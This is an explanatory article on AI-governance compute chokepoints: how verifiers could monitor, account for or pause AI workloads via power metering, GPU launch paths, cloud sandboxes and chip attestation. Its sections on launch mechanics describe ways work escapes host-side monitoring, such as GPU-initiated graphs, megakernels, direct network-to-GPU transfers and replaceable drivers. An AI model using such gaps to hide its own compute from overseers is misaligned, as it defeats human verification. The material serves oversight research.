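# Compute Chokepoints for Monitoring, Pausing and Accounting for AI Workloads

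## What a compute chokepoint is

A compute chokepoint is a point that AI work must pass on its way into, through or out of the hardware that runs it, and where someone could observe, count or stop it. Researchers in AI governance study what rules AI developers should follow and how anyone could check that they do. They look for chokepoints because outsiders otherwise have to rely almost entirely on what a developer tells them about what its computers are doing.

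Developers train and run AI models on accelerators ("chips" for short), which are processors that carry out very many multiplications and additions at once. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator needs a host to start work. The host is an ordinary computer with its own processor and operating system. It copies data and code into the accelerator's memory (a transfer), then sends the command that starts a program there (a launch). Transfers and launches pass through a chain of software, memory and circuits called the launch path. A data centre holds thousands of these machines. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to split it among many chips, which are joined by fast network links.

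Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Inference means using the model, for instance to answer a question. Both use the same basic arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring AI chips, Shavit (2023) put the speed of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip at 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, ten H100s would need about a year to perform the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A rougher unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. Training GPT-3 would take about 87,000 H100 chip-hours at that speed, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

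Leading developers now use chips in very large numbers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of more than 100,000 H100s and explain why this makes hardware a good place to apply rules. Chips are physical objects that one party can withhold from another, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send around the world. A few companies dominate the supply, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips.

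### Four tests

Work passes many points between a researcher's keyboard and a finished model, and most of them are poor places to check anything. A good chokepoint passes four tests:

- Work cannot avoid it. If there is another route, a cheater will take it.
- What passes there is informative. The signal has to differ between the cases the checker cares about, such as training and inference.
- Someone can act there, by blocking the work, slowing it or halting it.
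- The operator cannot falsify what it reports. The operator is the party that runs the chips and whose use of them is in question. The party that checks is the verifier, which might be a regulator, a cloud provider or another state.

Computer security has a similar, older list. Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for the requirements on the operating system component that decides which programs may access which files. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the text of a US government security control, requires this component to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested. The last requirement matters for AI chips too, because nobody can vouch for a checkpoint that is too complicated to examine.

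A data centre's electricity meter does well on some of the four tests and badly on one. Every computation uses electricity, so work cannot bypass the meter unless the site has a generator or power line the verifier does not know about. If a utility company owns the meter, the operator has little chance to falsify its readings, and the utility can also cut the supply. But the readings carry little information. A verifier cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modelling by power draw alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power metering as ready for coarse detection only, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection raises false alarms.

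Electricity can be a good signal of what a chip is doing if the meter is close to the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured a GPU's current from outside with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which was idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. A site meter adds the currents of thousands of chips into one number and probably loses most of this detail. Keeping the detail would require many sensors and someone to guard them.

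### Monitoring, accounting and pausing

The power to monitor AI workloads is different from the power to stop them. In *Weaponized interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) made this distinction for global networks such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use. A state can exploit such a network to gather information, which they call the "panopticon effect", or to shut an adversary out, the "chokepoint effect". Writers on AI compute use "chokepoint" more loosely, for both. They also need a third function, counting, which lies between the two.

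Monitoring means finding out what is running. It requires an informative signal that the operator cannot falsify, but the signal does not have to cover every chip at every moment. A verifier who checks at random moments, or checks a random sample of chips, will probably catch a violation that lasts for weeks on thousands of chips. The verifier does not need the power to intervene.

Accounting means finding out how much ran, and here gaps are what hurts. Suppose a verifier can explain 95% of what a site with 100,000 H100s did in a month. The other 5% is 5,000 chips, which at full speed could perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, or about forty GPT-3 training runs. The verifier may not need to know what the explained work was about, as long as the count is complete and the operator cannot lower it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) has cloud providers calculate each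 customer's compute with a formula taken from earlier work on cloud regulation:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. This total suits a rule about the size of a training run. A rule about how much a customer may rent at any moment has to use the available computing power instead, in FLOP per second, whether or not the customer uses it.

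Pausing stops work in a way that lets it resume later, whereas a shutdown ends the work or disables the hardware. Neither requires any information about what the work is, so even a circuit breaker is enough. Pausing does require a control that the operator cannot override and that reaches every chip involved, preferably without interrupting other people's work. It also raises the question of who holds the control, which hardly comes up with a meter. Ansari expects many states to reject remote off-switches for political reasons, because whoever holds the switch has power over everyone who bought the chips.

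These functions are at different stages of development. Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify an operator's claims or enforce rules. Most of those deployable today either monitor, as billing records do, or enforce rules administratively, as when a cloud provider closes an account. Mechanisms inside the chip that count FLOP or switch the chip off still need research and development.

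### Who is checking whom

Whether a chokepoint passes the falsification test depends on who the operator is and what it can do to the hardware, so a chokepoint that is sound with one operator can be worthless with another.

The easiest case is a cloud provider monitoring a tenant. The provider owns the building, the hosts and the chips, and the tenant rents time on them, normally without physical access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that providers could keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering law. Providers already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which Heim and colleagues think is probably enough to tell whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it used. The provider would need the customer's code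 and data to establish what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A tenant can also split its work among several providers, so that none of them sees the total.

When a regulator monitors an operator, the operator often holds the logs itself. Some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. Several jurisdictions have written compute thresholds into their rules, but Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. The regulator can use the law to demand records and punish a company that falsifies them. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid costs to tamper mostly with software, and existing protections can in principle handle much of that. For example, secure boot lets a chip start only with approved low-level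 software. The regulator and the operator can usually also rely on the chipmaker as a third party, though less easily where the operator designs its own chips, as Google does.

No court has authority over rival states that monitor each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement, and they assume that a state with ample resources will try to cheat. Such a state has the chips in its own buildings, and Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, the signed report that proves the chip's identity and which firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) it loaded. Ansari worries less about this, since opening and altering chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them.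 Ansari is more concerned about a hidden flaw inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect an entire production run.

Both sides face that threat. A state that buys chips from its rival's suppliers has reason to fear that a monitoring feature will leak its secrets, and the verifier has reason to fear that chips made on the other side will send false reports that favour their owner. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available ways to protect a chip's integrity from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proposing a monitor that contains no processor both sides have to trust. The monitor sits on the data centre's link to the outside world,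 which the paper calls a "communication chokepoint". Passive optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so that each can check the other's devices.

So trust in the hardware drops as the operator gains physical possession of the chips, then the skills to alter them, and finally perhaps influence over the factory. Two remedies recur in this literature. Ansari recommends the first, which is to settle for chips that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment, instead of trying to make chips that nobody can tamper with. The second is physical inspection of data centres, which Scher and Thiergart point out can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

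### Shavit's proposal and the three verification tasks

Shavit's 2023 paper is now mainly of historical interest, but later authors still build on its version of the idea, which had three parts. Firmware on each chip would save a copy of the weights in memory at random moments and keep a hash of it, a short fingerprint that only that copy could produce. The data centre operator would store a transcript of each training run, with its data and settings, so that the verifier could check whether that run would have produced those weights. Governments would track chip ownership through the supply chain, so that nobody could train on chips unknown to inspectors.

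Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds a telltale snapshot, and p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants, the number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

for a run that lasts as long as one inspection period. Take an owner of 100,000 H100s who trains a model of GPT-3's size in 30 days. The run occupies about 121 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one, so q is about 0.115%. A 90% chance of detection then takes some 2,000 inspections a month, or 24,300 a year. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP the figure falls to 771 a year, because a bigger run leaves traces on more chips. Shavit estimated that around 232 inspectors could cover runs of that size worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International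 Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged the gaps in the scheme. Chips that run AI also run climate models, and the firmware could not reliably distinguish the two uses, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. The scheme was about training, and Shavit mentioned inference only in passing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cover both training and inference, and they break the problem down by what a verifier has to establish. Operators first declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips over several months. The verifier then has three tasks:

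- Check the declared work. An operator might lie about what it ran, or might truthfully declare something that breaks the rules, so the verifier has to confirm both that the declaration is accurate and that the work is allowed.
- Rule out undeclared work at known sites. This is accounting: the declared jobs have to explain how the site's chips spent their time.
- Rule out hidden sites, including large collections of chips scattered over many places.

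If a verifier succeeds at all three tasks, there is nowhere left for a large-scale violation to happen. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could cover all three tasks. They stress that a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest task, since a sensible cheater will target the one where discovery is least likely. Small violations can also add up, such as a little unexplained compute at a known site plus a small hidden cluster, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task lower than the overall threshold.

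None of these tasks involves stopping a workload. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate step, though they list a temporary pause of a cluster among the demands a verifier could make when the evidence is ambiguous. No single chokepoint is enough for all of the tasks. A monitor on the launch path could help to check declared work and could reveal undeclared work on the same chips, but it is no use for chips the verifier does not know about.

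## How work is transferred to an accelerator and launched on it

Most AI developers write their programs in Python with a library such as PyTorch and rarely deal with the chip directly. A line of Python that multiplies two matrices looks much the same whether the host's processor or a GPU does the multiplication. Several layers of software turn that line into commands for the GPU. Nvidia calls its version of this software CUDA.

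*Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* (Bakita and Anderson, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds two lists of numbers on a GPU. The program reserves memory on the GPU, copies the lists there, launches a GPU program that adds them, copies the result back and frees the memory. The host normally places operations in a queue called a stream, which the GPU works through in order, and waits only when it needs a result.

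An AI model needs many more launches than this. Each PyTorch operation becomes one or more launches. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) cites counts of 261 and 550 for a single layer of a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks). This might help a monitor, since so many commands have to pass from host to chip.

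### From Python to the chip

Nvidia publishes the source code of only part of its driver, the software that operates the GPU, so outsiders long had to guess at what happens between a CUDA call and the hardware. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, captured the commands themselves. Their account, together with Bakita and Anderson's, gives the following path:

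1. PyTorch calls the CUDA runtime library, which offers functions for copying data and launching GPU programs. The runtime library passes the request to the driver.
2. The driver has two parts. The user-space driver runs inside the developer's own program, with no special privileges, and handles most requests. The kernel driver belongs to the core of the operating system and handles only what needs its privileges, such as giving a program access to a region of memory.
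3. The user-space driver translates the request into hardware commands and writes them to a command buffer, the pushbuffer, in units of 4 bytes.
4. It then adds an 8-byte entry to a circular queue, the GPFIFO. The entry gives the address and length of the new commands.
5. It announces the new work by writing a number to a register on the GPU, the "doorbell". The number identifies a channel, which is the set of queues and stored state through which a program uses the GPU.
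6. The chip's fetch engine, which Nvidia calls the PBDMA, reads the queue entry, collects the commands from the pushbuffer and hands them to the right part of the chip. Launches go to the compute engine, which contains the general-purpose cores. Large copies go to a copy engine, of which Nvidia's A100 has five.
7. When the work is done, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed place in memory. The host checks that place to find out whether it can go on.

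The commands are short and contain little information about the purpose of the work. In one of the traces printed by Yan and colleagues, 15 units (60 bytes) were enough to order a copy of 64 MB. The decoded part gives a source address, a destination address and a length, but nothing that distinguishes model weights from text or weather data. To tell these apart, a monitor would also have to read the 64 MB and know how to interpret it.

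On the machine that Yan and colleagues used, the driver handled copies below 24 KiB without the copy engines. It put the data into the pushbuffer along with the commands, and the compute engine wrote the data to its destination. This is faster for small copies, with a start-up delay of about 24 nanoseconds, compared with 500 for a copy engine. The host can send each token of a language model's prompt (a word or piece of a word) as a 4-byte number, so a prompt of 6,000 tokens fits below the limit, and anyone who watched only the copy engines would miss it.

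### What the operating system handles

With many devices, a program must send the operating system a request for each operation, and the operating system can log these requests. For GPUs this would be slow, because every request would interrupt the program while the operating system took over. Nvidia's driver avoids this delay by involving the kernel driver when a program starts to use the GPU. The kernel driver sets up a channel and maps the doorbell into the program's memory, giving the program an address where anything it writes goes straight to the GPU. From then on, the user-space driver rings the doorbell without going through the operating system.

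The operating system helps set up the channel but takes no part in individual launches. An ordinary system log can therefore record when a program opened a channel on a GPU, but not how many GPU programs it then launched. Bakita and Anderson write that this direct route makes launches "challenging to monitor".

The channel is a chokepoint, at least for work that comes from the host. Bakita and Anderson disabled all of a program's channels, then tried to launch GPU programs and copy data in various ways. Nothing completed until they enabled the channels again. They report the same result on all nine GPUs they tried, with designs from 2016 to 2022. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, also describe channels as the only way a GPU receives commands. (Their paper is about a mode in which the host and GPU encrypt what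 they send each other, so a device on the connection between them could not read it.) A channel therefore does well on two of the four tests, since work cannot avoid it and someone can act there, but it is hard to see what passes through it.

Yan and colleagues found a way to capture the commands a program submits to an accelerator, on a host they controlled. A program can ring the doorbell without the operating system but needs the operating system to get the doorbell's address, so they changed the kernel driver at the point where it provides that address. Their modified driver sets a watchpoint, a debugging feature of the host's processor that interrupts a program whenever it writes to a chosen address. At first they could detect writes to the doorbell but not see what was written, because the register always returned zero when read. They therefore gave the program an ordinary page of memory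 in place of the real doorbell. When the program writes to that page, the watchpoint pauses it and the modified driver reads the channel number. The driver uses the number to find the queue, its newest entry and the commands, which it decodes with definitions published by Nvidia. It then writes the number to the real doorbell and lets the program continue.

The record is complete because the program pauses at every submission. Yan and colleagues considered sampling the memory at intervals instead, but rejected this because samples would miss some submissions and catch others half-written. They aimed to understand performance and did not test the method as a safeguard. They ran it on one GPU, an Nvidia A40, and measured performance with the original driver, so those figures exclude the overhead of the pauses. The method also depends on a modified driver in the host's operating system, which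 an operator who controls the host could replace.

Even a complete record of the commands is hard to interpret, because many of those that Yan and colleagues captured have names that only Nvidia can explain. They analysed the size and number of submissions rather than guess at the meaning. The commands also do not show what the GPU does next. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *gpu_ext* that standard tracing tools on the host can follow commands to the driver but cannot see inside the GPU, where the chip itself decides how to distribute the work among its cores. They inserted small, automatically checked pieces of code into both the kernel driver and the GPU programs to help operators manage memory and scheduling, which required no changes to the applications. A verifier could in principle use the same hooks, but would again need control of the host's software.

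### Why launches and arithmetic have come apart

Even a trustworthy list of every doorbell write would not show a verifier how much computation was done, because one launch may add two short lists of numbers and the next may multiply two enormous matrices. Engineers have also been working for years to reduce the number of launches, because a GPU often sits idle between them. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization* cites measurements on two A100s that were idle 60–90% of the time while running mixture-of-experts models, and attributes much of this to gaps between launches and to waiting for data from other chips. There are ordinary commercial reasons to use all of the techniques below, so a verifier could not treat their use as suspicious.

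CUDA Graphs are probably the most familiar of these techniques. A program describes a whole sequence of operations once, with the order in which they depend on each other, and CUDA does most of the preparation in advance. The program can then launch the whole sequence with a single call, as often as it likes. Yan and colleagues measured chains of up to 2,000 small GPU programs under an older and a newer version of CUDA:

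| | CUDA 11.8 | CUDA 13.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host time to launch 1 program | 1.8 µs | 1.9 µs |
| Host time to launch 2,000 programs | 209 µs | 5.9 µs |
| Commands for 1 program | 328 bytes | 340 bytes |
| Commands for 2,000 programs | 45,476 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Doorbell writes as the chain grows | increasing | always one |

In the older version, the commands took up about 23 bytes per program, so a monitor could have roughly estimated the length of the chain from their size. In the newer version, they take up about one byte per program, and there is a single doorbell write whether the chain has one program or 2,000. Nvidia made this change for speed, and a monitor calibrated on the old version would have stopped working after a software update.

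Graphs can also contain loops and branches. Nvidia's *Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Conditional Nodes* (updated 2025) describes a WHILE node, which repeats part of a graph while a condition holds, and a SWITCH node, which chooses among several parts. A GPU program sets the condition as the graph runs, without returning control to the host. A verifier with a full copy of such a graph would therefore know what one round of the loop does, but not how many times it ran.

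Another way to save launches is to merge many GPU programs into one, called a megakernel, that stays on the chip while it works through all of their tasks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeMegakernel*, report that ordinary serving software runs 280 to 448 separate GPU programs on an H100 for every token a model produces. Their system uses AI coding agents to write a megakernel that does the same work in one launch. They made 14 megakernels for eight models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the megakernels ran on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang, a widely used serving program. Merging can therefore cut launches per token by a factor of several hundred while leaving the model and its answers practically unchanged. It also hides intermediate results. An outsider can read only the final output, so Li and colleagues had to build a special test to get at the values in between when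 they checked their megakernels for errors.

Megakernels have not replaced separate launches, and may never do so entirely. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026) mentions hand-built megakernels for models as large as Llama-70B, but finds that the best design uses from zero to four megakernels, depending on the model and on how many requests it handles at once. In *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) split two existing megakernels into separate launches that overlapped slightly. One split version was 5.7% faster than the original, and the other was about as fast as the original. This variety is unhelpful to a verifier because the same model can produce one launch per token or hundreds, and either may be the sensible choice.

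In both cases the host still starts each step, but CUDA also lets a GPU program launch a graph without the host, and a graph can even queue itself to run again. Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026), in *Blink*, used these features to build a complete system for serving language models. The host loads the model and prepares the graphs at start-up, then takes no further part. A small scheduling program runs on the GPU indefinitely, checking for new prompts, picking a suitable graph for each and launching it. Each launch takes about 2 microseconds, compared with 11 to 17 from the host. CUDA allows a running graph only 120 launches of this kind, so the scheduler replaces itself with a fresh copy whenever it reaches the limit, which leaves no upper bound on how many tokens the system can generate.

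While Blink is serving requests, the host launches nothing, so a monitor there has no launches to record. Siavashi and colleagues wanted to protect the service from other programs that compete for the host's processor. Under such competition, three standard serving systems kept only 28–54% of their speed, whereas Blink was unaffected. On an otherwise idle host, Blink also produced up to 2.1 times as many tokens per second and used up to 48.6% less energy per token. Blink is a research system and handles only inference, but gains of that size give operators a good reason to adopt something like it.

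A verifier who watched the host set up the work could still list the graphs available to run. According to *CUDA Graphs*, a chapter of Nvidia's programming guide, only the host can turn a graph's description into a form the GPU can launch, and the graph's structure is fixed from then on. The host must also upload the graph to the GPU before launch. For Blink, the list would contain 650 to 1,000 graphs per model, one for each combination of batch size and prompt length that Blink expects. The list would help show what kind of work the chip was ready for, but not how much of it the chip did.

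### Data that bypasses the host's memory

A verifier might monitor data instead of launches, most obviously in the host's main memory, where data traditionally stops on its way from a disk or network to the GPU. But stopping there also adds delay, and engineers have found ways to bypass it.

Since 2013, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA has let a network card use its own copying circuits to write directly into a GPU's memory. Originally, the host's processor still had to organise the transfers. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a GPU program can now give orders directly to the network card through NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication among GPUs. Not every card supports this, so NCCL also has a mode in which the GPU leaves its requests in a queue and the host's processor carries them out. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026)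 therefore warns against assuming that communication started by a GPU never involves the host. Whether the GPU or the host starts the transfer, traffic between servers still has to travel along a cable, where a network tap could pick it up.

Blink uses this route for prompts. A network card with its own small processor receives each request, converts the text into tokens and writes them into the GPU's memory. It collects the answer the same way, so neither the prompt nor the answer passes through the host's memory.

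Storage transfers have also come to rely less on the operating system. Nvidia's GPUDirect Storage moves data from a solid-state drive directly to the GPU, but the operating system still handles every request. *uGDS* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the host's processor send commands to the drive from user space. The operating system is needed only at the start, to hand over control of the drive and fix the GPU memory in place. For small reads in large batches, this was up to 12 times as fast as Nvidia's version. Some researchers have gone further by letting GPU programs send the commands. Wei and colleagues advise against this in most cases because it uses GPU computing power, and in most applications code on the host already determines what to move.

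As with the doorbell, a program needs the operating system to set up these direct routes, which open the GPU's memory to a network card or drive, but hardly needs it afterwards. A monitor in the operating system could record that a route exists, and perhaps refuse to open it, but would not detect what travels along it. Monitoring the GPU's channels would not help either, because the network card or drive does the copying rather than one of the GPU's engines.

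### A worked example with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a verifier could count every byte that reaches the chips, by any route. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the operator splits the weights across at least two chips. The operator loads the weights once, and they stay on the chips.

After that, the input is only tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in inference, one multiplication and one addition. In training it also has to work backwards from its error to find out how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much again and brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter. (The rule ignores some extra work on long texts, and for a mixture-of-experts model one should count only the parameters that each token uses.) With 4 bytes per token, the sums are:

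| | Bytes sent to the chips | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading the weights | 140 GB | almost none |
| One token, inference | 4 bytes | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| One token, training | 4 bytes | 4.2 × 10^11 |
| A billion tokens, inference | 4 GB | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| A billion tokens, training | 4 GB | 4.2 × 10^20 |

Loading the weights is the largest transfer, but it involves almost no computation. The computation comes later, when the operator sends tokens, and it would take 35 billion of them to match the weights in bytes. A billion tokens take up 4 GB, which even the fairly modest A40 that Yan and colleagues tested could receive in about a fifth of a second. Processing them would keep an H100 busy at full speed for about 39 hours in inference or 117 hours in training. Because the 4 GB are the same in both cases, an observer cannot tell from the number of bytes how much the chips computed or whether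 they were doing inference or training.

In practice, the link between data transferred and computation done is even weaker. A model generates the tokens of its answer on the chip and can feed them back in without any transfer, as Blink does. A short prompt may lead to a very long answer. Training from scratch does not need the initial 140 GB transfer, because the chips can generate the random starting weights themselves.

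The heavy traffic stays inside the chip's package. Li and colleagues note that a GPU has to reread the model's weights from its own memory each time the model produces a token. For this model that is 140 GB per step, which takes two H100s at least 21 milliseconds at 3,350 GB per second each. One step can serve many users at once, but with a single user, the chips read 140 GB from their own memory per step and receive at most 4 bytes from outside.

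Counting the bytes transferred can also lead a verifier to overestimate computation. Some operators use the host's memory or solid-state drives as overflow space when a model, or its record of a long conversation, does not fit on the GPU. Their systems may move many gigabytes back and forth while doing very little arithmetic. A limit on bytes would flag these operators and miss one with more GPU memory and a larger training run.

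### TPUs

Google's TPUs divide the work between host and chip in broadly the same way. According to *TorchTPU* (2026), a program on the host uses a software component called a PjRT client to compile a TPU program, launch it and copy data in and out. The host need not wait for the result. Only one user-space process at a time can use a given TPU, which makes it easier to tell whose work is running. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* adds that the host streams data into a queue from which the TPU loads it.

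GPUs and TPUs differ mainly in how much is fixed before a program runs. A GPU program can compute the memory addresses it reads and writes as it runs. *The Case for TPU-Accelerated Analytical Query Processing* (2026) explains that for a TPU, a compiler called XLA allocates every buffer and schedules every memory transfer in advance, and that it normally needs to know the size of every array. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* states that all TPU code must go through this compiler, which runs on the host. A compiled TPU program should therefore be more informative than a stream of GPU commands, and a verifier who could obtain it might estimate the FLOP in one run from the array sizes. The verifier would still need a trustworthy count of how many times the program ran.

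## Whether the launch path can be trusted as a place to monitor

The argument for monitoring AI work at launch has four premises:

- All work passes through the launch path.
- A monitor there can read what passes.
- What it reads shows how much work the chip does and of what kind.
- The operator cannot alter the monitor's report.

Each of these premises is false as stated, but a weaker version of each may still be useful. If they were all true, a verifier could use the launches as a complete record of what the chip did. The premise about the operator is the hardest to repair, because fixes for the other problems often rely on software that the operator could replace.

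### Work that bypasses the monitor

Bakita and Anderson's experiment with disabled channels supports the first premise for work that comes from the host. The main counterexample is work that the GPU starts itself, as in the Blink system. But Blink's host still has to load the code at start-up, so all work begins on the launch path, even if much of it never returns there. A monitor could perhaps refuse unapproved code.

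Data can also reach the GPU directly from a network card or a drive, without passing through the host's memory. One solution is to put the monitor at the edge of the chip, where every cable ends. Another, perhaps temporary, solution is Nvidia's confidential mode, in which the host and the GPU encrypt what they send each other. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct route from network card to GPU, so data from other servers has to go through the host's memory. A new standard called TDISP could reopen the direct route inside the encrypted boundary.

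A monitor must also be able to read the commands. The kernel driver that Yan and colleagues modified can do this by intercepting each program's request for the doorbell's address. This works only if the verifier controls the host and the commands are unencrypted, and both conditions often fail.

### What a list of launches reveals

Even a complete list of launches is a poor measure of computation, since the same model may need one launch per token or several hundred. Confidential mode could help to protect a monitor's report, but it will probably make this problem worse because it gives operators a strong reason to launch less often. On a B200, an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per launch with the mode on and 3.45 with it off. They then simulated one step of a language model serving eight requests at once. The step used about 181 launches and took 2.41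 times as long in confidential mode. When they packed all the launches into a single CUDA graph, it took only 1.04 times as long, and they advise customers to always use full graphs.

A verifier can still use elapsed time to put an upper limit on the amount of computation. An H100 cannot perform more than about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, which is its peak speed multiplied by the time, however few launches it receives. The kind of work is harder to establish, but a verifier doesn't have to infer it from the commands alone. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that developers could make a specific claim about a workload, which the monitor would then only have to check. They also suggest comparing the commands with other data, such as memory contents, network traffic and power use, because an operator who falsified one source would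 have to falsify the others to match. They add that commands are informative only if the chip can be relied on to execute them as given.

### Four places to put a monitor

The operator's ability to alter the report depends mostly on where the monitor sits:

| Place | Who controls it | Where it would serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver on the host | Whoever administers the host, or the tenant if it rents a whole virtual machine | A cloud provider monitoring tenants who use the provider's driver |
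| Sandbox or hypervisor | The cloud provider | A cloud provider monitoring its tenants, as long as they do not use confidential mode |
| Signed firmware on the chip | The chipmaker | A provider or regulator that has the chipmaker's help; between rival states, only as a stopgap |
| Separate processor at the chip's edge | The parties that must jointly approve its software | All three settings, including rival states |

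An operator who controls the host can replace a modified driver, but a sandbox is harder for a tenant to reach. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a working example, in which a sandbox for untrusted programs places a component called nvproxy between the program and Nvidia's driver. When the program sends the driver a request, nvproxy copies it and forwards it to the host only if it is on an approved list. The program runs unmodified, and according to gVisor the effect on GPU-heavy work is negligible.

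Nvproxy shows that a provider can put a gate on the route to the driver without ruining performance, but it does not yet monitor AI work. It is built to protect the host, so it changes requests as little as possible and does not check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes. Its approved list also has to match the exact driver version, because Nvidia can change the format of requests between releases. More importantly, programs do not launch work through these requests. Like the operating system, the proxy handles the set-up of a channel but does not see what the program then sends through it. A provider could probably combine the two approaches, because a sandboxed program's request for the doorbell's address also goes to the sandbox first, but gVisor describes no such feature.

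A hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines, puts the provider in a similar position when tenants bring their own operating system and driver. The hypervisor manages each virtual machine's memory and can normally read it.

The owner of a data centre can replace any software on the host, including the driver, the sandbox and the hypervisor. A cloud provider can use this software to monitor its tenants, but a regulator monitoring an AI company or state that owns its data centre would need some proof of which software was running.

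### Secure boot and attestation

Firmware is harder to replace, because secure boot rejects code without the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia has documented this process only in part. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together for the H100 by intercepting exchanges between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. Several components inside the GPU share the work:

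- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early, after checks on its own firmware. It then checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the next processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip. It agrees on a secret with the driver, and the two sides derive their encryption keys from it.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) switches on confidential mode, sets aside a protected region of GPU memory and can check signed commands before the GPU executes them. It also appears to produce the attestation report, although Nvidia once attributed that task to the FSP.
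- The copy engines encrypt data that leaves the protected region and decrypt data that enters it.

Attestation then lets someone outside the chip check the result:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip.
2. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to create an attestation key.
3. The chip signs a report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, with hashes of firmware and settings, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
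4. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has been revoked.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

If everything matches, the verifier has confirmed that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip and that it loaded the expected firmware. But the report doesn't record which programs the GPU ran afterward or how many FLOP it performed, so a chip training a forbidden model could produce the same report as an idle one.

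The host's processor can produce a similar report on the software in a virtual machine. Companies such as EQTY Lab want to extend this into a record of the work itself. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start and a session key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs has evidence of what ran in that environment, but the operator may also have run something outside it.

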